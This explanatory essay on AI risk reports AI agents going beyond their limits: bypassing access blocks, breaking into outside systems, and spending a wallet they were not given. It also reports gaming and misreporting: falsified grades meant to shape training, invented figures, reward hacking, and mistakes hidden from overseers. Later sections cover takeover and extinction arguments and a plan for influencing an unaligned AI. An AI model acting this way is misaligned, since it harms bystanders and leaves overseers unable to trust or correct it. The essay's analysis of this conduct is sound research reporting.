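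Lynch and colleagues also asked models to grade transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an order, for example to help with mass surveillance. They told the graders that developers would use any transcript marked "non-compliant" to train future models not to refuse such orders. Claude Mythos Preview gave the false answer, "compliant", in 85.6% of cases. When the researchers said instead that "compliant" transcripts would serve as the bad examples, the rate fell to 16.7%. The transcripts were the same, so the model was choosing answers for their effect on training. Giving it the option to decline cut the false answers to 4.4%.

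Mythos Preview is newer than Haiku 4.5, so Anthropic had already trained blackmail out of its models by then, but a different kind of dishonesty remained. A developer can't rely on a grader that falsifies its grades whenever it disapproves of how people will use them, even if many people would sympathise with a machine that resists mass surveillance.

None of these rates measures how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary work. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures and tailored their scenarios to particular models, so they warn against using the figures to rank companies. In 12 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 20 sabotage runs, the output also mentioned that the situation might be a test.

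### Incidents that reached real systems

In the real incidents, nobody had designed the situation to elicit misbehavior. Most happened while developers were training or testing their own systems, before any customer was involved, but they harmed outsiders.

OpenAI began publishing reports of misbehaviour by its AI agents in September 2026 and had published 19 by mid-October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes several of them. The earliest incident dates from January and the latest from 6 October. Most happened in May or June, months before OpenAI discovered or disclosed them.

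In one case that OpenAI rated critical, an agent was doing a research task when a government website blocked its request for data. The agent bypassed the access controls and downloaded 24 years of figures on hospital beds. In its written reasoning, it questioned several times whether this was ethical. OpenAI described the model as "highly persistent" and acknowledged that the automated grader scoring its work had not consistently flagged this kind of behaviour. In another critical case, a model that was looking up public data entered an organisation's internal systems and changed them.

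A third agent needed to make a payment to finish a test, so it paid from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it, at the owner's expense. According to OpenAI, the model reasoned that because the wallet's details were public, anyone could have stolen the money, and that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

Other cases involved deception. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, describes a model that was asked a routine question about earnings in a Californian county. It used exposed credentials without permission and, when it still could not find the figures, invented them. This would have misled anyone who relied on the answer. In several cases, models also tried to hide mistakes or misconduct from the people overseeing them.

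The case that drew the most political attention took place in Australia on 18 June 2026. According to the AI Incident Database, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past repeated blocks by the country's Medicare statistics service, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. The incident harmed the Australian government, but officials know of no personal Medicare information that the agent reached. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026).

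In July an OpenAI agent spent days inside the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, trying to cheat on an internal test. According to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2026), the agent also compromised four accounts at four other companies. OpenAI's explanation included persistence on seemingly impossible tasks and "reward hacking", earning a high score in a way the developer did not intend. The same persistence would explain the Medicare breach.

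Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between July and September 2026. Each began with a security exercise in which the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. The models were also running without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its products. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic explains what each model did.

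| Model | What it did | Who bore the harm | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library, then used leaked credentials to enter a live database | Operators of the 15 systems that installed the package, including the security firm that owned the database | Recklessness, and biased reasoning about whether the internet was real |
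| Internal research model | Lost its target when the machine shut down, then broke into a stranger's system | An unrelated organisation | It checked whether the internet was real but misread the evidence in favour of continuing |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistook a real company for the fictional one, copied user data and deleted an account | The company and its users | Recklessness: it knew the company was real and assumed it had permission |
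| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside system, changed its settings and read one person's details | The system's owner and that person | It tried eight times to give up an impossible task, but the exit command did not work |

Incidents in everyday use are harder to study because outsiders see little of them. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, collects 24 incidents from public documents. METR believes that most of them occurred in real use. But 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models and the other three from OpenAI, so the collection mainly reflects which companies disclose incidents.

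One case from everyday use resembles the blackmail experiments. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous agent, MJ Rathbun, that offered a change to matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reconsider. The agent targeted the person whose decision had blocked it, whereas most of the agents in the other incidents harmed strangers they had taken little account of.

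### Error, role-play, recklessness or a conflicting goal

In July, Anthropic attributed its first three incidents mainly to operational failure. It thought its models had attacked real targets because they mistook their environment for a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September. The configuration error explains how the models reached the internet, but not what they did there. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI's agent in Australia bypassed barriers that were working.

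Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic tested how much this belief mattered. It showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1%. The researchers then replayed the moment when the model decided to publish the package, adding stronger hints that the internet was real. The hints raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without them. Telling the model outright that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, but it still looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

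The belief in a simulation therefore looks more like an excuse than a cause. It may not be entirely an excuse, because many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and this may have taught its models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

A different kind of role-play might explain the blackmail of 2025. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) reported that Anthropic mainly blames internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found experimental support for this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained small language models from scratch on different amounts of text about how AI systems behave, and found that such text contributes to misalignment. This would explain where the behaviour came from, but as The Next Web (2026) points out, the harm is the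 same if the AI was only playing a part.

Reckless pursuit of the assigned task fits most of the evidence best. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of replays. The rate fell to 23% when the company's system displayed a notice forbidding access, and to zero when the operator forbade access. When the researchers gave the internal research model a way to report a broken task without penalty, it quit every time within four steps of losing its target, which a system set on doing damage would not have done. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of its four incidents, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight.

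But reckless models don't stop reliably. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped at once in 90% of replays. Once it had taken three more steps after the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. The internal research model had stopped its attack on its own when it recognised a real company, but it did so again in only 5.5% of replays.

Training can produce this kind of recklessness. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, suspects that OpenAI's automated graders missed some cheating and rewarded it, making more cheating likely. Anthropic found supporting evidence in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of the eight released models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. That model's proxy goal had become a high score, which left out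 considerations such as other people's property.

The line between recklessness and a conflicting goal is not sharp. Zvi Mowshowitz writes on the blog thezvi that models show early forms of instrumental convergence when they circumvent restrictions to complete a task. Mythos 5, for example, needed an email address to publish its package and a phone number to register the address, so it tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. The example also supports those who doubt that such behaviour grows into a quest for power, because the model sought money only briefly and completed its registration through a free email provider.

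There is less evidence that present AI systems act on goals of their own. During training, an unreleased OpenAI model left notes for its future self 27 times, telling itself that it owed its users no subservience. Forlini reports no harm from this, and the notes closely resemble the prompts people write to make chatbots drop their rules. The models that blackmailed, sabotaged and misgraded in staged tests did put an aim of their own above their instructions, but researchers had designed those tests to bring out such conflicts.

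### Which cases count as unfriendly

These systems lacked the power to do great harm, so none of them is unfriendly in the strict sense. Mythos 5 comes closest among the real cases. Nobody at Anthropic wanted the package published, and the model kept going despite evidence that copies of it could interpret correctly. Like the hypothetical accounts agent that hid repairs from its owner, it had learned to pursue success at other people's expense, and a kinder operator would not have changed that.

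The breaches in Australia and at the hospital-data site are also cases of misalignment, because OpenAI had asked for research, not intrusion. The model that helped the founder deceive his investors did what its user wanted. That is misuse, which only the broad reading could cover.

On the broad reading, which requires only expected harm, Mythos 5 is unfriendly when it runs for hours without safeguards on an open connection. Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when the usual safeguards are on and nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack. If that is right, the label applies to the combination of the model and its working conditions. The early version of Opus 4.6 hardly fits even the broad reading, because a working exit command would probably have prevented the incident.

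### From these cases to more capable systems

The harms so far are intrusion, deception and damage to data. Nobody died in these incidents, and the developers could still end the runs. The incidents show that a capable system can harm bystanders without being hostile to them, as the argument about indifferent AI predicted. A more skilled agent with the same disregard for permission could do far more damage, especially if its owner had put it in charge of a hospital's records or a bank's payments. The incidents are not evidence that such an agent would seek power over people in general.

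They also don't show how common the behaviour is. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only these four incidents this severe, but most of the transcripts came from settings where a model could not have done anything similar. OpenAI reports cases voluntarily, and it adopted its reporting rules after others had exposed a case. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) revealed that the company's agents had been using the site as a message board and that the company had kept quiet about it for weeks.

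More capable models do not always behave worse. Anthropic rebuilt the security exercise as a simulation and ran each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its more capable successor, Mythos 5.1. Training probably explains part of the difference. Anthropic trained Mythos 5 without some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now calls this a mistake. A version that received more of these exercises showed less biased reasoning in scenarios it had not trained on, with a median score of 2 rather than 4 on a ten-point scale where 1 is best. This is further evidence that alignment training can carry over to new situations.

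But Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment as severe as that of Mythos 5, because nobody had thought to test an impossible exercise with mixed signs of whether it was real. More capable models may also get better at recognising a test and behaving well until it is over. If they do, a falling rate of harm in simulations will become less reliable evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

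## Which harms short of extinction does the literature name, and how do experts rank them?

The AI agents that misbehaved in 2026 copied data, deleted an account and spent somebody else's money. Writers on AI risk also describe much larger harms that people would survive, from mass unemployment to permanent subjection. Some of these count as existential catastrophes, as extinction does, because they would permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential.

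### Catastrophes that leave people alive

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by how many people they would affect and how badly. He called a harm terminal if it kills its victims or permanently leaves them unable to live the sort of life they aspire to. Examples include a lifetime prison sentence for one person and permanent enslavement for a people. An existential risk threatens humanity as a whole with a terminal harm. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible, but Bostrom classed it as endurable for humanity because humanity could eventually recover.

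Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes. The first, bangs, consists of sudden extinctions, and Yudkowsky placed most unfriendly AI in this class. Bostrom's AI example resembles Minsky's theorem-proving machine, except that Bostrom's AI turns the whole solar system into a calculator.

In a crunch, human life continues but humanity never develops into a far more capable "posthuman" civilisation. Bostrom gave no AI example, and the closest case is a world government that permanently halts progress and uses advanced surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt. AI could do much of that surveillance. Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs.

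A shriek is a future in which a posthuman civilisation arises but achieves only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. Misalignment could cause one if a badly programmed superintelligence took over and carried out its faulty goals. Misuse could cause one if a small group controlled the first superintelligence and used it to set up a repressive world government. A badly programmed superintelligence could cause either a bang or a shriek, depending on whether its goals lead it to kill people.

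In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation slowly and irrevocably loses the things people value. Bostrom worried mainly that evolution would cause this. In a race to colonise space, for example, replicators that used all their resources to send out more colonists would crowd out those that kept some for other purposes. This resembles structural risk because it could happen without anyone wanting it.

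In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) reclassified existential risks by how they affect technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has nearly as much economic productivity and control over nature as is feasible. Humanity might die out before reaching that point (human extinction), survive without ever reaching it (permanent stagnation), reach it in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed" (flawed realization), or reach it with good prospects and later ruin them (subsequent ruination). An AI takeover with survivors would usually count as a flawed realization, because the machines would have the advanced technology and people would have little say in its use. Bostrom observed that most earlier discussion had dealt only with extinction.

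He treats the other three as comparably serious because permanent stagnation or subjection could forfeit nearly as much of humanity's future as extinction would. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living about a century, there is room for 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth a hundred million lives in expectation.

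The calculation assumes that the value of lives adds up and that it doesn't matter when a life takes place. Many people reject one or both assumptions, but they can still think permanent subjection is terrible because of what it does to the people who live under it.

The definition also has odd results, because it depends on what a disaster does to the long-term future, not on how much its victims suffer. A free and comfortable society that stopped inventing things forever would be an existential catastrophe, but a worldwide AI-run tyranny that collapsed after fifty years would not.

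### Suffering, purpose and influence

In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished three risks by what they would be like for people: existential risk, in which everyone dies; suffering risk, in which everyone wishes they were dead; and "ikigai risk", named after the Japanese word for a reason to live, in which people survive but lose their sense of purpose. Yampolskiy uses "existential" more narrowly than Bostrom, who also applies the term to a future of permanent suffering. A loss of purpose would be existential in Bostrom's sense only if it were permanent and drastic.

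In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes catastrophes by how they arise. Decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. Accumulative risk comes from many smaller harms caused by AI, including manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. These gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. For example, a country might normally get through a long blackout, but not if its citizens no longer believe public announcements and its government can no longer pay for repairs.

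If accumulative risk is real, harms that look minor can contribute to an existential catastrophe. But listing harms does not show that they will build up. Societies also repair damage by passing laws, changing suppliers or voting governments out. Proponents have to show that AI would cause damage faster than people could repair it, or would weaken the institutions that repair it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent human disempowerment as humanity's loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction, with no realistic way to get it back. This could happen even if people were still numerous, healthy and rich. Handing decisions to machines does not count as disempowerment if people can still challenge those decisions, change the machines' objectives or replace the machines. People can also keep their influence without supervising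 everything a machine does.

This definition is demanding because it requires the loss of influence to be permanent. Even if people have little influence now, or fail to regain it by a particular date, they might still be able to regain it later. The definition also doesn't specify whose influence counts. If a few hundred people control all the powerful AI systems, some humans still direct civilisation, but nearly everyone else has lost their say. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that judging disempowerment depends partly on whose interests are represented.

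The table below compares the main harms by their typical effects.

| Harm | Who is harmed | Do people survive? | Can it be reversed? | Does it require a misaligned AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Everyone | No | No | No; misuse could also cause it |
| AI takeover with survivors | Everyone | Some or all | Probably not, while the AI keeps its power | Yes, by definition |
| Seizure of power by a small group using AI | Everyone outside the group | Mostly | Perhaps, unless AI makes revolt impossible | No |
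| Lasting mass suffering | People, and perhaps other beings that can feel | Yes | Depends on who or what causes it | No |
| Gradual disempowerment | Nearly everyone | Yes | Yes at first, but perhaps not later | No |
| Displacement from work | Workers and their dependants | Yes | Lost income can be replaced; lost purpose may be harder to restore | No |
| Loss of control over workplaces | Workers under algorithmic management, in which software assigns, monitors or rates their work | Yes | Yes, by employers, unions or law | No |
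| Erosion of rights | People whom AI systems watch or judge | Mostly | Usually, while courts and elections work | No |

Of the harms in the table, only an AI takeover requires a misaligned AI. AI that obeys its operators could cause all the others, so solving the technical problem of alignment would not rule them out. A harm can be reversed only if its victims, or people acting for them, keep enough power to change things.

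### How 272 experts rated the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to compare these harms. It reports a study of 272 experts from 37 countries that used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times without knowing who gave which answer. After each round, they see the group's ratings and reasons and can change their own ratings. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

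Participants needed either two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The list covered 24 risks, from discrimination and loss of privacy to misaligned goals. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people had the relevant expertise for each risk.

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each was by 2030. The middle level, "substantial", could mean 1 to 99 deaths or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. The top level, "catastrophic", started at a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion, or an intangible harm such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. MIT FutureTech, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology research group that led the work, told experts in its published survey instructions to use the highest level that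 applied if a risk could cause several types of harm.

The experts assessed the risks under two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies add no new safeguards against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

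| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

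The order within this top five means little, since the severity scores differ by at most 0.05 points and all the ranges overlap. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. Even with mitigations, they gave every risk at least a 5% chance.

Power centralisation ranked high on every measure. It was also among the three greatest concerns of 23.5% of the experts, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. One participant said that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which strengthens their position.

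The experts did not rank misaligned goals among the top five harms for severity, but they put the chance of a catastrophe from them at about 17% under business as usual, close to their figure for power centralisation. They expected mitigations to reduce the risk from misaligned goals to 9%.

Displacement from work falls under "inequality and unemployment", a category that also covers worse jobs and workers' dependence on their employers. The experts gave this category an 11% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations, slightly higher than for misaligned goals. Saeri and colleagues argue that such risks persist because they come from market structure and the distribution of wealth, which safeguards built into AI models can't change.

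Loss of human agency ranked outside the top five both for severity and among the experts' greatest concerns. The five-year horizon may partly explain this, since an expert could think a slow loss of influence is the worst danger and still give it a low score because it will not be complete by 2030. One participant chose it as a top concern for a similar reason, expecting people to neglect it during the years when they could do most to prevent it.

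### What the ratings can and cannot tell us

A "catastrophe" in this study is usually far less severe than an existential catastrophe. One participant pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, they would lose $100 billion. That would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole was doing well. Permanent worldwide authoritarian rule belongs to the same severity level, although Saeri and colleagues concede that it might be more comparable to over 100 million deaths. The experts gave inequality and power centralisation each an 11% chance of catastrophe with mitigations, but they may have been thinking of outcomes that differ greatly in severity.

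Another participant asked whether to count all the harm or only the extra harm compared with a world without AI. The choice matters most for old problems such as cybercrime and inequality. A high rating may mean that AI makes the problem much worse, or only that the problem is already very harmful and now involves AI.

Adding the ratings together would also be wrong. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers explain that the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. For instance, an AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

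Most experts expected substantial harm, but they differed widely on the probability of catastrophe, a disagreement that the average figures do not show. They differed especially on misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, which have no historical record to go by. Some participants said that AI has no goals of its own and merely reflects human values. One replied that a coding agent that deletes a company's database while working through its checklist is pursuing a goal in every sense that matters. Another expected many narrow AI agents to cause many moderate harms, and so gave less probability to both the mildest and the worst outcomes.

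The sceptics' comments may already be out of date, because the final round took place in November 2025, before OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into outside systems. One sceptic wrote that AI tools were not yet advanced enough to create their own goals. The break-ins showed little sign of independent goals, but the agents did choose harmful steps that nobody had asked for.

Saeri and colleagues also warn that their panel may be unusually worried. Some members volunteered, and each rated the risks in their own field. Specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting. In forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe much more strictly, for example as 800 million deaths, estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The stricter definition explains much of the gap between these estimates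 and the panel's, but it is unclear how much is due to the choice of experts.

The study is better evidence of which risks specialists take seriously than of how likely those risks are. Its clearest result on harms short of extinction is that the experts' estimates of catastrophe from power centralisation and from inequality were in the same range as their estimates for misaligned machines. They also doubted that modest safeguards would deal with either power centralisation or inequality.

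### Surveys that ask about extinction and disempowerment together

For a larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people in 2023 who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A different group was asked how likely this outcome was to result from human inability to control AI, and their median answer was 10%.

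The second question describes only one way the outcome in the first could happen, so its probability should not be higher. Yet the median doubled, which suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate and that naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. The wording also combines extinction with a future that people survive, so a researcher who expects humanity to live under permanent AI rule would give the same high answer as one who expects everyone to die.

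These figures can't be compared directly with those from the Delphi study. Grace and colleagues' main question had no deadline and concerned permanent outcomes, whereas Saeri and colleagues asked about the years to 2030 and counted even a recoverable financial loss. The same person could put the risk from misaligned goals at 17% in one survey and 5% in the other without contradiction.

Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern various scenarios deserved. About 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations and 71% for AI worsening economic inequality. Specialists in both surveys were seriously worried about harms short of extinction that obedient AI systems could cause.

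The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio led with contributions from more than a hundred experts, reviews the evidence on AI risks. It groups them into misuse, malfunctions (including loss of control over AI) and systemic risks (including effects on jobs and human autonomy), but does not rank them. The report says experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is.

### Does talk of extinction distract from lesser harms?

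Critics have long complained that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI is already causing. A commentary in The Wire Science asks why the people who build and profit from AI are leading the calls to focus on existential risk. It suggests they do so partly because pointing to a hypothetical threat demands less sacrifice than dealing with present harms.

The complaint is that hearing about extinction might make the public less concerned about everyday harms, and that companies might use the subject to avoid regulation or expense. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society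 or emphasised its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then compared how worried the groups were about different risks.

Reading headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about it without reducing their concern about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, they were much more concerned about present problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses than about existential risk. Gilardi said in a University of Zurich statement that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

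The LessWrong post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* welcomes the result and argues that people should generally assume such claims of distraction are false. It objects to Hoes's description of existential risk as "sci-fi doom", but notes that a researcher with this attitude was hardly biased towards the finding. Registering the plans in advance also protects against bias.

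The experiments are good evidence that reading an alarming headline does not reduce people's other worries. They don't show what happens after years of such headlines, or whether people who say they are equally concerned also vote, donate or campaign as they did before. Hoes and Gilardi also did not test the claim about companies. Legislatures have limited time and research funders have limited money, so their attention could shift even if public opinion stays the same. Finding out would require evidence from budgets, legislative agendas and lobbying records.

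Warnings about extinction may move too few people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for campaign groups, argue that messages about existential risk have not led to sustained public action. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to connect extinction with their own lives. Concern rises more when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that immediate harms worry people most.

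People who accept Bostrom's view of priorities would intentionally shift their attention from other harms to existential ones. He proposed that people acting out of an impersonal concern for humanity should generally give priority to avoiding existential catastrophe, because so many future lives depend on it. A donor who agrees has a reason to move money from a charity that helps displaced workers to one that studies AI takeover. How much the displaced workers lose depends partly on whether Kasirzadeh is right about accumulative risk. If economic disruption and lost rights can build up into an existential catastrophe, the same donor also has a reason to fund work on them.

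## If an unfriendly AI took control, would people survive, and on what terms?

The researchers who have thought most about the question disagree about whether a misaligned AI that had seized effectively all power would kill everyone or leave people alive. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, expect everyone to die. Others who also fear a takeover think extinction after one is much less likely, and some expect survivors to live comfortably but have no say in the future. No takeover has happened, so all these probabilities are personal judgements. They also assume that a takeover has occurred, so a 25% chance of extinction after a takeover, for example, has to be multiplied by the chance of a takeover to give the overall risk of extinction by that route.

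### The case that indifference kills

Soares said on the Clearer Thinking podcast in 2025 that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. The argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that some resources, such as energy, are useful for almost any goal. Plants, animals and people contain some energy, the Sun supplies far more, and an AI could use both. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, a structure called a Dyson sphere, the Earth would freeze even if the AI never attacked anyone.

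Soares also thinks people would be a threat, because people who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might compete with the first. He expects it would be easier for an AI to kill people than to watch them closely enough to prevent this. The researcher Carl Shulman disagrees, because several AI guards for every person would use little energy compared with the amount needed to keep that person alive.

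*Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI would not keep people as workers or trading partners, because humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car arrived. The remaining horses are kept because some people enjoy having them around. An AI could keep people for the same reason, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it unlikely to care about humans even a little.

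Some optimists argue that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone. Yudkowsky replied with a calculation in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). If the Earth has radius r and lies at distance d from the Sun, the share of sunlight that reaches it is

πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)²

The Earth's radius is about 6.4 million metres and its distance from the Sun is about 150 billion metres, so it receives roughly 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) but left a gap for the Earth would lose that share of the energy. The same share of the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and he will not send a stranger $77 merely because he can afford it.

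An AI could keep people alive with few of its resources, but that doesn't give it a reason to do so. Yudkowsky adds that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so an AI that wanted to keep eight billion people alive could do so with 800 gigawatts, a tiny part of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. It could do this even in a much smaller solar system, whereas an AI indifferent to people would take that sunlight no matter how much it already had.

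Readers objected that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at around $100 million, and another thought he would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction. These are fair complaints about the example, but both apply only if Arnault cares about the cause. Yudkowsky argues that people's survival depends on the AI caring about them, and that how little it would have to give up matters only if it does.

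Yudkowsky also has to assume that at least one AI would want all the sunlight. He argues that companies train AI systems to solve hard problems, which makes the systems persistent. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 model found that the computer it was supposed to break into had failed to start. It exploited a flaw in the test to start a new copy of that computer, with instructions to print the secret it was looking for. The agents that broke into real systems in 2026 were persistent in the same way. But an AI can be persistent at a limited task without wanting unlimited energy. Yudkowsky has a better argument for a world with many superintelligences, where a single ambitious one would be enough to take the sunlight. Even a lazy AI might find that the easiest way to get its work done was to build an ambitious successor.

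### Why slight concern might be enough

The safety researcher Paul Christiano doubts that AIs would be completely indifferent to people. He estimates that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and Christiano thinks most societies would spend far more than that on many minor causes. An AI would therefore need only a very weak preference for people's survival to spare them.

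In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says that to keep people alive, the AI would have to slow its industrial growth, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. Because the universe is expanding, distant galaxies keep moving out of reach, so any delay would leave some that the AI could never get to. Greenblatt puts the loss at probably well under a billionth of everything the AI could eventually control.

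Vladimir Nesov's essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) cites an estimate that about four billion galaxies are within reach, so even a billionth of them is four galaxies, each with perhaps a hundred billion stars. Whether an AI would give up that much to keep people alive depends on how it values them. If it sets aside a small fixed share of its resources for people, it could use that share to save humanity. But if it values humanity as much as a thousand stars, it would let people die to gain the four galaxies, even though it would prefer a world with people in it if it had to give up nothing.

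Critics expect a superintelligence to care about people in the second way, if at all. Greenblatt thinks the first way is fairly natural. He argues that even people who judge actions mainly by their total benefits probably wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. Showing that an AI would need few resources to keep people alive can't settle this disagreement, because it is about the form the AI's preferences would take.

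An AI could also end up caring about something other than living people. Soares expects that any weak preferences it had about humans would become distorted. In a parable on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he imagines an AI that burns humanity for fuel and then fills galaxies with puppet shows, because the vaguely human-shaped puppets satisfy drives it acquired in training. One of Greenblatt's readers made the same point by comparing this to a plush toy that satisfies somebody's wish for a pet.

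Language models learn from human writing, so an AGI descended from them might inherit some human kindness. It is unclear whether that would help people, because humans treat some weaker creatures well and others badly. They fund nature reserves to protect some animals, for example, but spend much more on meat.

Competition could prevent even an AI that sincerely cares about people from protecting them. Christiano thinks conflict among AIs is the most likely reason people would die after a takeover. Delaying its plans by two days to spare people would hardly matter to an AI without rivals, but an AI in a race could lose everything by it. If AIs also build their own successors, those that devote no resources to people may gradually displace those that devote a few.

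### Bargains with distant or hypothetical parties

An AI that didn't care about people might still keep them alive if it expected someone else to reward it for doing so, such as aliens who would trade something for living humans. Greenblatt also considers acausal trade, in which the parties never communicate, but each predicts what the other would do and acts on that prediction. Similarly, a hiker might leave firewood in a mountain hut because she expects that strangers who reason as she does have left some in the next one.

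David Matolcsi turned this idea into a plan in *You can in fact bamboozle an unaligned AI* (2024). If people somewhere build an aligned superintelligence and settle much of the universe, they then run many simulations of societies that are about to build AGI, realistic enough to fool a newly built AI. If an AI takes over a simulated world but spares the people there and changes its own code so that it can never harm them, the simulators give it ten real planets. If it harms people, or first tries to find out whether it is in a simulation, it gets at most a server to run on.

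An AI that had taken over the real Earth could not rule out that it was in one of these simulations. If it gives that possibility a probability of p, then by sparing people it gains ten planets with probability p and loses one planet, the Earth, with probability 1 − p. An AI that only wants as many planets as possible should therefore spare them if 10p is greater than 1 − p, which is true when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. Matolcsi published the plan mainly to give a future AI evidence that some people would carry it out.

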